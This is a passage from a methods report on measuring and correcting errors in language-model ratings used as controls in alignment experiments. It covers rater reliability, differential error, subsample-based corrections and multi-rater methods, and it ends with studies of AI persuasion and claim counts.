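The correlation between the model and one person understates the model's reliability, because the person makes mistakes too. With two people, *H*₁ and *H*₂, the researcher can separate the two sources of error:

*r* = corr(*W*, *H*₁) × corr(*W*, *H*₂) / corr(*H*₁, *H*₂)

All three correlations are within a condition. If the model correlates at 0.6 with each person and the two people correlate at 0.5 with each other, *r* is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72. The formula assumes that the three raters' errors are unrelated. If polished prose misleads both the model and the people, their shared error counts as quality and *r* is too high.

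A rater may be dependable for one condition or property and not another, so *r* is worth calculating for each. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries that people had also rated. They fitted a psychometric model that estimates each summary's quality after allowing for each rater's strictness and each property's difficulty, then measured how far individual ratings differed from its predictions.

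The models' and people's estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but the sizes of their stray errors correlated at only 0.15. When only expert raters and the larger models were included, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was only 0.09 for stray errors. The models' ratings were most erratic for factual consistency with the source article, while people's were most erratic for coherence. Stray errors can also reflect reasonable disagreement, so they don't show who was right, but they suggest that a rater validated for coherence needs a separate check before it rates consistency.

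### Estimating differential error

For each text in the sample, the researcher subtracts the average human rating from the model's rating. The estimate of *k* is the average gap in the treated condition minus the average gap in the comparison condition. A rater that is equally harsh in both conditions correctly gets a *k* of zero.

The two sets of ratings must be on the same scale first. Suppose the rater compresses its scores, so that a one-point difference in quality becomes half a point. The quality gap in the worked example shrinks from 1 to 0.5, and the subtraction gives a *k* of −0.5, although compression alone does no harm in a control. The researcher can avoid this false alarm by dividing the model's scores by

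cov(*W*, *H*₁) / cov(*H*₂, *H*₁)

again within conditions. This ratio is the number of points by which the model's score rises for each point of quality on the human scale. Random human error doesn't distort it, as long as the raters' errors are unrelated.

The number of texts needed in each condition, for an 80% chance of detecting a given *k* at the 5% significance level, is

*n* = 15.7 × *s*² / *k*²

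where *s* is the standard deviation of the rater-minus-human gap within a condition. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level, the power and the fact that the comparison involves two averages. With *s* = 1, detecting a *k* of 0.5 takes about 63 texts per condition, and a *k* of 0.2 takes about 392. In the worked example, errors of those sizes would shift the estimated effect of authorship by 0.17 and 0.07.

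In the example, *s* would be 1 if the model and a single person each had an error variance of 0.5. Averaging two people's ratings lowers *s*² to 0.75 and reduces the number of texts required for a *k* of 0.5 from 63 to 47. This takes more human work in total, 94 ratings per condition instead of 63, so the main reason to add a second person is to be able to estimate *r*.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-labelled texts per condition when the labels are used to correct an estimate, but 30 is rather few for testing differential error. With *s* = 1, a sample of that size has adequate power to detect only a *k* of 0.72 or more. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that differential error is absent, and the researcher should report an interval. Even with 63 texts per condition, the 95% interval extends 0.35 either side of the estimated *k*, which corresponds to 0.12 either side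 of the estimated effect of authorship.

If *k* is clearly not zero, the next step is to find out why. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) offers a statistical model in which measurable features of the texts explain the gap between human and LLM ratings. For example, a gap that grows with text length suggests a length bias.

### Other raters and constructed pairs

Once the human ratings exist, testing raters from other model families takes little extra work, and their errors may well differ in direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, a test of three small open-weight models on six labelling tasks, found that one model, Zephyr, systematically avoided harmful labels, but that the three models' errors had no common direction. If the estimated effect of authorship persists with raters whose *k* differs, it is unlikely to come from one rater's quirks.

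An experimenter who suspects that the rater responds to an irrelevant feature, such as markdown formatting, can test this by having it score two versions of a text that differ only in that feature. Suppose formatting adds 0.3 points to a proposal's score, and 80% of model-written proposals use it but only 10% of human-written ones. Formatting then contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to *k*. This test needs no human quality ratings, but someone has to confirm that the feature is irrelevant.

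The other kind of test uses pairs with a known difference in quality. The researcher might delete the budget from some human-written and some model-written proposals and check that the score falls by about the same amount in both groups.

A rater can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, a rater that gives every text the same score would be unaffected by formatting but would miss real differences. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave two Qwen models pairs of identical answers, and pairs in which one answer was known to be better, for 102 tasks. Neither model ever preferred one identical answer to the other. With a neutral prompt, they chose the better answer 82% and 87% of the time. With a stricter prompt, this fell to 59% and 79%, but the test with identical answers did not detect this drop. In a larger set of 485 tasks, another model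 passed both tests overall but, with the strict prompt, chose the better answer in only 58 of the 154 tasks about following precise instructions.

### Fixing the rater before seeing outcomes

Usami and colleagues treat any change to the model, prompt, settings or software that reads the answers as creating a new judge. Validation therefore applies to one exact configuration, which the researcher should fix before looking at the subject model's choices. Otherwise the researcher could pick whichever rater gives a convenient result. The five raters in the table of agreement figures all look acceptable, but depending on which one is used, the results support a bias in one direction, a bias in the other, or no bias.

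The texts used to improve the prompt must also be separate from the validation sample. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments as improving the prompt, such as rewording it after looking over some disagreements, because the rater then fits the sample better than it fits the remaining texts.

A company may withdraw a validated model. In nine labelling tasks, Cheng and colleagues found that whenever a closed model did best, they could not detect a difference between its performance and that of at least one open-weight model. An open-weight model is therefore a sensible backup, but it needs its own check because two models with equal accuracy can differ in *k*.

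### When the human ratings are wrong

People can be poor judges too. Cheng and colleagues distinguish a model's agreement with the human reference from its agreement with the truth, which nobody observes. If a person labels 85% of texts correctly, a perfect model will agree with that person 85% of the time, while a model that copies the person's mistakes will agree 100% of the time. In Cheng and colleagues' tasks, experts were at least more consistent than crowdworkers, with kappa between annotators 0.1 to 0.4 higher.

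Random human error averages out within each condition, so its only effect on the estimate of *k* is a larger *s*, which requires a larger sample. Human error that differs between conditions is much more serious, because the procedure estimates the model's *k* minus the people's. If people recognise machine prose and mark it down by 0.3, a fair rater will appear to over-score it by 0.3. Hiding the author's name doesn't prevent this. A definition based on checkable requirements reduces this risk, and the constructed pairs provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's taste in prose.

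Random human error matters more when the researcher treats the result obtained with human ratings as the correct answer. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) examines this with 10,489 American television advertisements and 14,164 human annotations. Two people often disagree about whether an advertisement tells a story. When such a label is the cause under study, human error shrinks the estimated effect to the true effect multiplied by the reliability of the human rating, and labelling more advertisements doesn't correct this. Uncorrected model labels sometimes gave estimates closer to a figure adjusted for human unreliability than human labels did, particularly for the features people disagreed on most. An earlier version, by Overgoor, Knight and Bart (2025), took the human results as the standard and reported that model labels could produce significant effects in the opposite direction.

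The same caution applies when ratings are used as controls. In the worked example, controlling for human ratings with a reliability of 0.7 would leave a spurious effect of 0.15. A rater model that produces the same estimate leaves the same residual confounding.

For cases where no reliable human benchmark exists, Hansen (2025), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, proposes testing whether a language model can reconstruct passages from the measurements. Success would show that the ratings carry information about the text, but the rater could still treat human and model prose differently, so the test can't replace the estimate of *k*.

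### How published studies validate their ratings

For *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading social science journals for papers published between 2022 and late 2025 that used a language model as a measuring instrument. They found 27 papers with 50 measurement tasks. The papers reported no validation for eight tasks, five of which were used in a main analysis. For 39 of the other 42, researchers compared the model's output with an existing measure of the same concept. Only one kind of validation was reported for 28 of the 42.

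The comparisons were often weak. Most used percentage agreement or a measure of association such as correlation. One set of reference labels covered 50 posts out of 68,000. For 29 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Desai and colleagues excluded most studies of how models behave, so these figures describe a neighbouring field rather than alignment research.

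One paper in the review had a model label headlines for four concepts and validated only the one most central to its question. Controls are rarely central, so they are probably the variables most likely to go unvalidated. Another paper discarded posts that triggered the model's content filter. In an alignment experiment, harmful text may be much more common in one condition, and dropping unscored text would then remove more data from that condition.

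Safety benchmarks have similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues used its published data to report that four of the nine safety benchmarks lacked a definition of what they measured and eight lacked a human baseline.

### What an alignment evaluation should disclose

The checklists by Arawjo, Gupta and colleagues, and Chehbouni and colleagues all ask for the judge's version, prompt and settings. Those by Arawjo and by Gupta and colleagues also ask how well the judge agreed with human ratings, while Chehbouni and colleagues ask more generally how the researchers tested its validity and reliability. A rating used as a control calls for some further details:

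- the definition of the construct, the reason for holding it fixed, and the estimated effect with and without the control
- the rater's model version, prompt, temperature and number of calls per text, and whether it shares a family with the subject model or with any model that wrote the texts
- how many texts the rater refused or failed to score in each condition, and the exact rule for any cut-off, since small changes to the judge or threshold moved emergent misalignment rates severalfold
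- how the researchers drew the human sample, how many texts it contained per condition, who rated them, what the raters could see, and how well they agreed with one another
- *r* for each condition and *k* with a confidence interval, together with the bias that both imply for the main estimate
- the results with every other rater and prompt that the researchers tried, and which one they had chosen in advance
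- the texts and ratings themselves, or a sample if the content is hazardous, so that other people can look for faulty items

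## Correcting estimates for imperfect ratings

Duan and Pelger point out that human ratings used only to report an agreement rate don't enter the estimate, so they don't reduce its bias. Researchers could instead use the same ratings to correct the estimate. Researchers who have no human ratings can at least calculate how unreliable the rater would have to be to account for the result.

### A check that needs no new data

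The check uses three numbers from the original analysis: *B*, the estimated effect of authorship; *M*, the coefficient on the rating; and *D*, the gap in average rating between the conditions. Under classical error, *M* is the true slope multiplied by the conditional reliability *r*. The regression therefore subtracted *MD* from the raw gap when it should have subtracted *MD*/*r*. Subtracting the remainder gives

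true effect = *B* − *MD*(1 − *r*)/*r*

which is zero when the reliability equals

*r*\* = *MD* / (*MD* + *B*)

In the worked example, *M* = 0.333, *D* = 1 and *B* = 0.167, so *r*\* = 0.333/0.5 = 2/3. This matches the rating's actual reliability, and the true effect is zero. The same output would imply a true effect of 0.083 if the reliability were 0.8, and −0.056 if it were 0.6.

The denominator, *MD* + *B*, is the raw gap, so *r*\* is the share of the raw gap that the control removed. A reader can calculate it for any paper that reports an effect with and without the control. In the résumé study by Xu, Li and Jiang, adjustment cut DeepSeek-V3's preference for its own summaries over LLaMA's from 69 percentage points to 15.5, so *r*\* is 53.5/69, or about 0.78. This is approximate because they adjusted for several proxies at once. But the reliability of word counts and matching scores as measures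 of quality could easily be below 0.78, so the remaining 15.5 points are weak evidence of self-preference.

A low *r*\* is not reassuring by itself, because a rating that is almost pure noise hardly changes the estimate. Its *r*\* is therefore near zero, but so is its reliability, *r*. The researcher needs separate evidence that *r* is higher than *r*\*.

The check can also mislead when the error isn't classical. In every row below, the true effect is zero and the reliability is 2/3:

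| Error in the rating | *M* | *D* | *B* | *r*\* | What the check suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 0.333 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.67 | Random error explains the result |
| Also under-scores model-written proposals by 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.33 | A real preference for machine authorship |
| Half of the error variance shared with the subject (*h* = 0.5) | 0.417 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.83 | A real bias against machine authorship |

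Even a researcher who knew the reliability exactly would draw the wrong conclusion in the last two rows. Statisticians have more elaborate corrections for noisy variables, such as regression calibration and SIMEX. SIMEX adds noise to see how the estimate changes, then extrapolates back to no noise. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, warn that these methods also depend on the error being nondifferential.

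If *B* and *MD* have opposite signs, *r*\* falls outside 0 to 1. In that case, random error can't have created the effect and has probably made it look smaller than it is.

### Correcting with a random subsample

Human ratings of a random subsample allow a correction that makes no assumption about the rater model's errors. Suppose the experiment has 10,000 proposals, and people rate 500 of them, drawn at random. Suppose for now that these human ratings are perfect. The researcher then takes four steps:

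1. Fit the regression on all 10,000 proposals with the model's ratings. The effect of authorship comes out at 0.167.
2. Fit the same regression on the 500 proposals with the human ratings, which gives 0.010.
3. Fit it on the same 500 proposals with the model's ratings, which gives 0.170.
4. Add the difference between the two subsample estimates to the full-data estimate: 0.167 + (0.010 − 0.170) = 0.007.

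Among the 500 proposals, using the model's ratings instead of the human ones raised the estimate by 0.160. The 500 are a random sample, so the model's ratings should have raised the full-data estimate by about the same amount.

Kluger and colleagues call this the Predict-Then-Debias estimator and trace it to work by Chen and Chen in 2000. In the first step, their version uses only the proposals that have no human ratings. In large samples, the two versions are equally precise if the subsample is drawn by simple random sampling and the researcher uses the optimal weights described below.

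The human ratings alone would have given an estimate of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.10, which is too imprecise to be much use. The difference between the two subsample estimates has a standard error of only 0.038, because both regressions use the same 500 values of *Y* and most of the noise in *Y* cancels. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.043, and its 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.09. The uncorrected estimate has a smaller standard error, 0.022, but it is biased.

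Kluger and colleagues calculate the interval by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw 10,000 rows from the data with replacement and redo all the steps. The middle 95% of the corrected estimates form the interval. Their method also lets the researcher give the model's ratings less weight when they are poor. With the best weight, the interval is no wider in large samples than one from the human ratings alone.

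They tested the method on covariates as well as outcomes, which few studies of such corrections had done. In one test they estimated how night-time lights relate to house prices, controlling for income and road density. Each of 10,000 simulations drew 40,000 places, but only 1,500 had true values for lights and roads. The rest had predictions from daytime satellite images. Treating the predictions as data consistently overestimated the coefficient on lights. The estimate from only the 1,500 complete cases was right on average, but it varied so much that it was sometimes further from the truth than the biased one. The corrected estimate was approximately unbiased and varied less than the one from the complete cases.

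### Why the rater may be biased but the subsample may not

If the rater model under-scores model-written proposals by 0.5, the full-data estimate rises to 0.333. The subsample estimate that uses the model's ratings rises by the same amount, apart from sampling error, so the errors cancel. Errors that the rater shares with the subject model cancel in the same way. The researcher doesn't need to know *r*, *k* or *h*, and a better rater only makes the interval narrower. The result is the estimate that the researcher would have obtained if people had rated everything. If quality is a mediator that the analysis shouldn't control for, the correction gives a more accurate estimate of the wrong quantity.

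The cancellation fails if the subsample isn't representative. Suppose the researcher sends people only the proposals that several models scored identically, because those are quick to rate. If the rater model makes almost no errors on these proposals, the two subsample estimates agree, the correction is about zero, and the spurious 0.167 remains.

The researcher may give some texts a higher chance of selection than others, as long as every text has a known chance above zero. A text with a 1 in 20 chance then counts as 20 texts. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement with Validation Samples*, a lecture for economists, warn that keyword filters break this rule. Researchers often label only texts that contain certain words, which gives all other texts no chance of selection. A language model's errors probably depend on the words in the text, so its errors on the labeled texts may differ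 from its errors on the rest.

People also need to rate texts from both conditions. A correction estimated only on human-written proposals assumes that the rater makes the same errors on model-written ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a 2026 paper on scoring models' answers, similarly finds that comparisons between two models are more fragile than an estimate for one, because the judge's calibration may not hold equally for both.

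### Correcting averages instead of the final estimate

Two better-known methods were designed mainly for ratings used as outcomes. One of them, prediction-powered inference, corrects the loss, the measure of misfit that a regression minimises. Kluger and colleagues explain that with predicted covariates the corrected loss may no longer have a single lowest point, in which case the method's guarantees don't apply. Their own method avoids this problem by correcting the finished estimate instead of the loss.

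The other method is design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced for text analysis in the social sciences. It replaces each model rating with

corrected rating = prediction + (human rating − prediction) / chance of selection

and leaves the prediction unchanged for texts that nobody rated. The prediction comes from a statistical model trained on the human-rated texts, with the language model's label as one of its inputs. Suppose 20 proposals each deserve a 4, the prediction for each is 3, and a person rates one of them, chosen at random. That proposal gets 3 + (4 − 3) × 20 = 23 and the other 19 keep their 3. The average is 80/20 = 4, which is correct.

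Only averages matter when these corrected ratings are the outcome, but the errors in individual ratings would make them a very poor control. In the worked example, where people rate 5% of proposals and the model's own score is the prediction, the corrected ratings would have an error variance of 9.5 and a conditional reliability of about 0.10. Controlling for them would leave a spurious effect of 0.45, almost the whole raw gap of 0.5.

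A regression that controls for quality uses the quality data only through a few averages: those of quality, its square, and its products with authorship and with the outcome. The researcher can therefore correct the regression by correcting each average, using the human-rated subsample and Dell and Rambachan's formula. In the worked example, the model's ratings have a within-group variance of 1.5. The subsample shows that this is 0.5 too high, so the corrected variance is 1. The covariance between ratings and favour, 0.5, needs no correction. The slope is then 0.5/1 = 0.5 instead of 0.333, and the estimated effect of authorship is zero.

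### AI-Powered Inference

Duan and Pelger's method, AI-Powered Inference, also corrects these averages. In addition, it combines ratings from several models and prompts, giving more weight to the more useful ones, and directs human effort to texts where those ratings seem least reliable, as measured by how much they disagree.

In their study of financial headlines and the next month's stock returns, they had 107,495 observations and human labels for 5,320 of them:

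| Method | Estimated effect of sentiment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve model-prompt pairs, uncorrected | 0.083 to 0.226 | – |
| Human labels only | 0.561 | −0.03 to 1.15 |
| AI-Powered Inference | 0.312 | 0.01 to 0.61 |

The corrected interval is roughly half as long as the one from human labels alone. Getting an interval this short from human labels alone would have taken nearly four times as many labels. The evidence that the uncorrected estimates are biased is weaker, because all 12 fall inside the corrected interval. Sentiment was also the variable under study here, not a control.

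The weights and the targeting were essential in Duan and Pelger's simulations. When they weighted three artificial raters equally and chose texts for labelling uniformly at random, the corrected intervals were about three to four times as long as those from human labels alone. With estimated weights and targeting, the corrected intervals were about 30% shorter than those from human labels alone in two of three scenarios. In the third, where the raters were accurate for typical texts but very inaccurate for extreme ones, the intervals were only about 10% shorter and contained the true value 88% of the time instead of 95%. Duan and Pelger attribute the shortfall to the small pilot sample of 125 texts from which the method learned which texts to target.

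Disagreement can't reveal errors that all the models share, so choosing texts by disagreement may direct people away from the texts where their ratings matter most. This would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, because every text keeps some chance of selection.

Studies of ratings used as outcomes also found that a poor rater can reduce precision. *Generative Augmented Inference* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the model's labels were 54% accurate and prediction-powered inference did substantially worse than human labels alone. The paper's alternative uses the model's output only as an input for predicting the human label. In large samples, this method is never less precise than human labels alone if the researcher chooses texts uniformly at random.

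*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared the two better-known methods on four datasets. Design-based supervised learning did better overall, but its performance varied more between datasets. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) found that asking the rater for probabilities instead of a single label reduced the error of corrected estimates by 3 to 21% with a correction in the style of prediction-powered inference, and by 1 to 4% with design-based supervised learning.

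### Explicit bias correction

Some methods need few or no human ratings, but they require assumptions about the rater's errors. The most direct calculates the bias and subtracts it. For yes-or-no labels, Battaglia and colleagues estimate the share of false positives from a checked sample, use a formula to convert it into a bias, and shift the confidence interval by that amount without changing its width. The checked sample can be very small compared with the full dataset. Egami and Shin add that this sample needs only the true and machine-made labels, not outcomes.

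In *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates*, Christensen and Hansen (2026) describe corrections that don't require extensive human checking and provide a Python package, ValidMLInference. They apply the corrections to estimates of how salaries relate to remote work and how long-run interest rates react to the sentiment of the US central bank's policy statements.

This approach needs fewer labels because it assumes a structure for the error. In the simplest case, Battaglia and colleagues assume that the measured value carries no further information about the outcome once the true value is known, so *h* is zero in the notation used here. They say the assumption can be relaxed if the researcher models how the shared error affects the outcome. That is difficult when the outcome is a language model's choice and the rating comes from another language model.

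Their theory also assumes the measurement error is small, with a bias about as large as the sampling error. This is reasonable for a highly accurate classifier, like the one that produced their remote-work labels. But in the worked example with 10,000 proposals, the bias is more than seven times the standard error, so a correction designed for small errors may be inaccurate.

### One rater as an instrument for another

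The next method uses a second rater to correct the slope. Two raters score every proposal:

*W*₁ = *Q* + *u*₁ and *W*₂ = *Q* + *u*₂

The ordinary slope is too flat because the variance of *W*₁ includes the variance of its error. The covariance between *W*₁ and *W*₂ doesn't include it if the two errors are unrelated. The researcher can therefore calculate the slope as

cov(*Y*, *W*₂) / cov(*W*₁, *W*₂)

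within each condition. In the worked example this is 0.5/1 = 0.5, the true value, and the estimated effect of authorship is zero. Economists call *W*₂ an instrument for *W*₁.

Each rater's error must be unrelated to true quality, to authorship, to the other rater's error and to everything else that affects the subject's favour. Two language models are unlikely to meet the last two conditions. The frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested had an error correlation of 0.56. Suppose each rater's error has a variance of 0.5, and the two raters share half of it. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and the covariance between their ratings is 1.25 instead of 1. The estimated effect of authorship is 0.1 if the subject model ignores the shared error, zero if it weighs the error as heavily as quality, and −0.2 if it weighs the error three times as heavily. Averaging an unlimited number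 of such raters would give the same estimates, because the instrument also removes only each rater's private error.

It doesn't remove differential error either, because the gap in average rating still comes from *W*₁. If that rater scores model-written proposals 0.5 too high, the estimate is −0.25 even with a perfect slope.

A human rating is a more plausible instrument for a model's rating, because people probably share fewer of the model's errors. The person's random mistakes don't affect either covariance on average. Afrin and Shihab give similar advice for a related method, which uses two outside measures of quality to estimate the error that judges share. They find the method most credible when the two measures work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge model, and less credible when both are closely related language models.

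If people rate only a small sample, the researcher uses it to learn how to predict the human rating from the model's rating, then applies the prediction to the full data. The usual confidence intervals for this method assume that the labelled (human-rated) and unlabelled samples are similar in size. In a simulation by Battaglia and colleagues with far more unlabelled than labelled data, the intervals contained the true value too rarely.

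### Three or more imperfect raters

A researcher with three raters can estimate how often each one is wrong without knowing any correct answers. If three models each label every proposal as good or bad, there are eight possible combinations of labels. Their frequencies must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are the share of proposals that are truly good and each model's two error rates, one for good proposals and one for bad. The seven numbers determine these unknowns if the models' errors are independent for proposals of the same true quality and the models do better than guessing. Without the second assumption, "good" and "bad" could be swapped.

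Egami and Shin build on this idea in a method they published in August 2026. It handles categories rather than graded scores, and the category can be a predictor or an outcome in the later analysis. Because some texts are harder for every model to classify, the method also relaxes the independence assumption by letting error rates depend on features of the text, such as its length, its language or an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises its content). The errors need to be independent only among texts with the same true label and features.

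Including features of the proposals in the analysis deals with shared errors that those features capture. If all three models overrate long proposals, for example, the analysis can include length. A shared tendency to overrate proposals containing certain phrases is harder to handle, because the researcher may not know about it. Adding more detailed features doesn't solve the problem, since features detailed enough to capture every cause of error would probably also determine whether the proposal is good, leaving no good and bad proposals with the same features to compare.

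With more than three raters, the data supply more numbers than there are unknowns, and Egami and Shin use the surplus to test the independence assumption. They recommend choosing models from different families and varying the prompts at random. The test can detect an error that two of five models share. But if all five make the same error, their answers fit the assumption perfectly, and "good" comes to mean whatever the models collectively rate as good. Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't reveal a fully shared error applies here. This may be acceptable to a researcher who wants to hold perceived quality fixed, but the test can't show whether the method has held true quality fixed.

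Egami and Shin report that their method performed well in a validation study where independence held only approximately. They also describe a method by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer that allows any amount of shared error. That method requires outside information about the raters, such as limits on each rater's accuracy, and gives a range for the effect instead of a single estimate.

### Choosing a method

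| Method | Human ratings needed | Main assumption about errors | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability check (*r*\*) | None, but *r* must come from somewhere | Classical error | Differential or shared error |
| Subsample correction (Kluger and colleagues; Duan and Pelger) | A random subsample from both conditions | None about the rater model | Unrepresentative subsample, or faulty human ratings |
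| Explicit bias correction (Battaglia and colleagues; Christensen and Hansen) | Few or none | A known structure, usually with small errors | Errors shared with the subject model, or large errors |
| Second model as instrument | None | Errors unrelated to each other and to the subject's choices | Shared or differential error |
| Three or more models (Egami and Shin) | None | Independent errors, given the true label and text features | Errors common to all the models |

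Subsample correction is the safest choice for an experiment on a language model. The other methods assume away some or all of the error that the rater shares with other models or with the subject, and the available evidence suggests that this error is large. Dell and Rambachan likewise argue that trying several models isn't an adequate substitute for human labels, because the models' biases are often correlated.

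But subsample correction is only as good as the human ratings it uses. If their conditional reliability is 0.7, the corrected estimate in the worked example is centred on 0.15 instead of zero. Duan and Pelger note that researchers can correct this bias if they can estimate the variance of the human error. With two independent human ratings of each text in the subsample, researchers can use one as an instrument for the other in step 2, which brings the estimate back to zero on average. Two people's errors are more likely to be independent than two language models' errors, but if polished prose impresses both raters, part of the bias will remain.

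The correction can't remove human error that differs between conditions. If people mark model-written proposals down by 0.3 but make no other errors, the corrected estimate is centred on 0.15, and extra ratings by people with the same bias don't help. Replacing people with a strong language model has the same weakness. The correction removes the cheap rater's departures from the strong model but leaves any errors they share, which Duan and Pelger call "the uncorrectable case".

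### How many human ratings a model can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these corrections when a judge model's verdicts are the outcome. They considered a researcher who uses a judge to mark another model's answers as right or wrong and wants to know how often the answers are right. If the judge's verdicts are no more accurate than the answers it marks, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human verdicts needed by more than half.

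Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The most informative judge with that accuracy marks all ten wrong answers as wrong, along with ten right ones. Its verdicts then have a squared correlation (*ρ*²) of 0.44 with the truth. Any number of such verdicts can multiply the effective number of human verdicts by at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²), which here is 1.8. A judge that called every answer correct would also be right 90% of the time, but its verdicts would not reduce the number of human verdicts needed.

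In tests on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving was almost always less than a factor of two, and often much less. The exceptions were strong judges marking much weaker models. The models tested are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used, and evaluators of a new frontier model often have no stronger judge available. The limit rises when the judge makes fewer mistakes in marking answers than the other model makes in producing them, and could reach a factor of four if the judge makes half as many. Judges are most likely to have this advantage on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

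The factor-of-two limit does not apply directly to a rating used as a control, but a similar calculation does. For a simple random subsample of *n* human ratings among *N* texts, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from

*nN* / (*n* + (*N* − *n*)(1 − *ρ*²))

human ratings alone. Dell and Rambachan give this formula for averages, and Kluger and colleagues give an equivalent one for regression coefficients. Here *ρ* is the correlation, over repeated samples, between the estimate based on human ratings and the one based on the model's.

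In the worked example, *ρ*² is 0.67 for estimating the average quality of one group, so the rater model could at most make each human rating count as three. For the effect of authorship, *ρ*² is higher, at 0.86, because both regressions contain the same noise in *Y*. The 500 human ratings then give the same precision as about 2,750 would without the rater model, and with unlimited unlabelled proposals each one would count as about seven. The gain depends heavily on the variance of that noise. If it were 0.1 instead of 1, each human rating would count as at most two, although 500 human ratings alone would then already give a standard error of about 0.03.

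## Changing a property experimentally instead of rating it

An experimenter who controls the texts can sometimes avoid the errors in both model and human ratings by keeping quality the same across conditions. This sets the true quality gap *d* in the formulas to zero, so there is no confounding for a rating to remove.

### Same text, different label

Suppose the researcher in the worked example shows the subject model every proposal twice, in separate conversations, once labelled as a person's work and once as a model's. The wording, and therefore the quality, is the same both times, so any difference in how much the model favours the proposal is the effect of the label plus noise. The model has no memory of the first conversation during the second, whereas a human participant would remember the proposal.

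Chae and colleagues used this design when they told judges that a selection was or wasn't their own. It tests whether a model responds to being told who wrote a text, but not whether it responds to machine prose, and the two effects can be very different. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite a finding that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive to people. In their own experiments, they did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and the AI changed opinions more than champion debaters did.

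### Same items, several subject models

A researcher who wants to compare subject models can give them all the same proposals. Suppose model A favours machine authorship by 0.2, model B has no such preference, and both give quality a weight of 0.5. If the machine-written proposals are one unit higher in quality, the raw gaps in their favour are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. The difference of 0.2 is correct even though nobody has rated the proposals, because quality adds 0.5 to both gaps and cancels.

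This works only if both models give quality the same weight. If B's weight is 0.3, its raw gap is 0.3 and the difference grows to 0.4, half of which has nothing to do with authorship. The comparison also can't show whether either model is biased, because a bias that both models share cancels along with quality.

### Counting claims across randomly assigned prompts

Neither design helps when the researcher wants to know the effect of something in the text itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of what makes AI persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, which told the model, for instance, to use facts and evidence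 or to tell stories.

The prompt that asked for facts shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. GPT-4o then extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search rated their accuracy. Across the prompts, the average number of claims per conversation correlated with persuasion at 0.76, though the 95% interval was very wide (0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Across all the experimental conditions, claim counts explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

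To validate the coding, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages and rated their accuracy. Their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, and their accuracy ratings at 0.84. Few model-coded variables are checked this carefully, but both correlations probably overstate the coding's accuracy. The researchers chose messages with claim counts spread evenly from 0 to 10 and accuracy from 0 to 100, whereas the average message contained only 0.7 claims, and a wider spread raises a correlation. All 198 messages also came from one version of GPT-4o, so the check didn't test whether the counts were equally accurate for other models.

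Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, differences in persuasion between prompts are effects of the prompts, but not necessarily of the claims, since a prompt that asks for facts may also change a message's length, tone and structure. In the terms used earlier, the prompt is an instrument for the number of claims, and it is valid only if it affects persuasion only through that number.

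Another result suggests that the number of claims only partly explains persuasion. In one condition, a second model chose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. For open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 15% of the gain.

### Limiting length and speed

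The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues included a direct intervention. All persuaders argued for the same ten policy positions, so differences between issues couldn't explain differences between persuaders. The strongest human group consisted of 43 elite debaters, who had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the message length and response time of the debaters:

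| Persuader | Words per message | Delay | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | about 5 | −4.1 points |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Claim counts again tracked persuasion closely, with the logarithm of the average count explaining 89% of the variation across 13 human and AI conditions. After adjustment for claim counts, the difference between human and AI persuaders was no longer significant.

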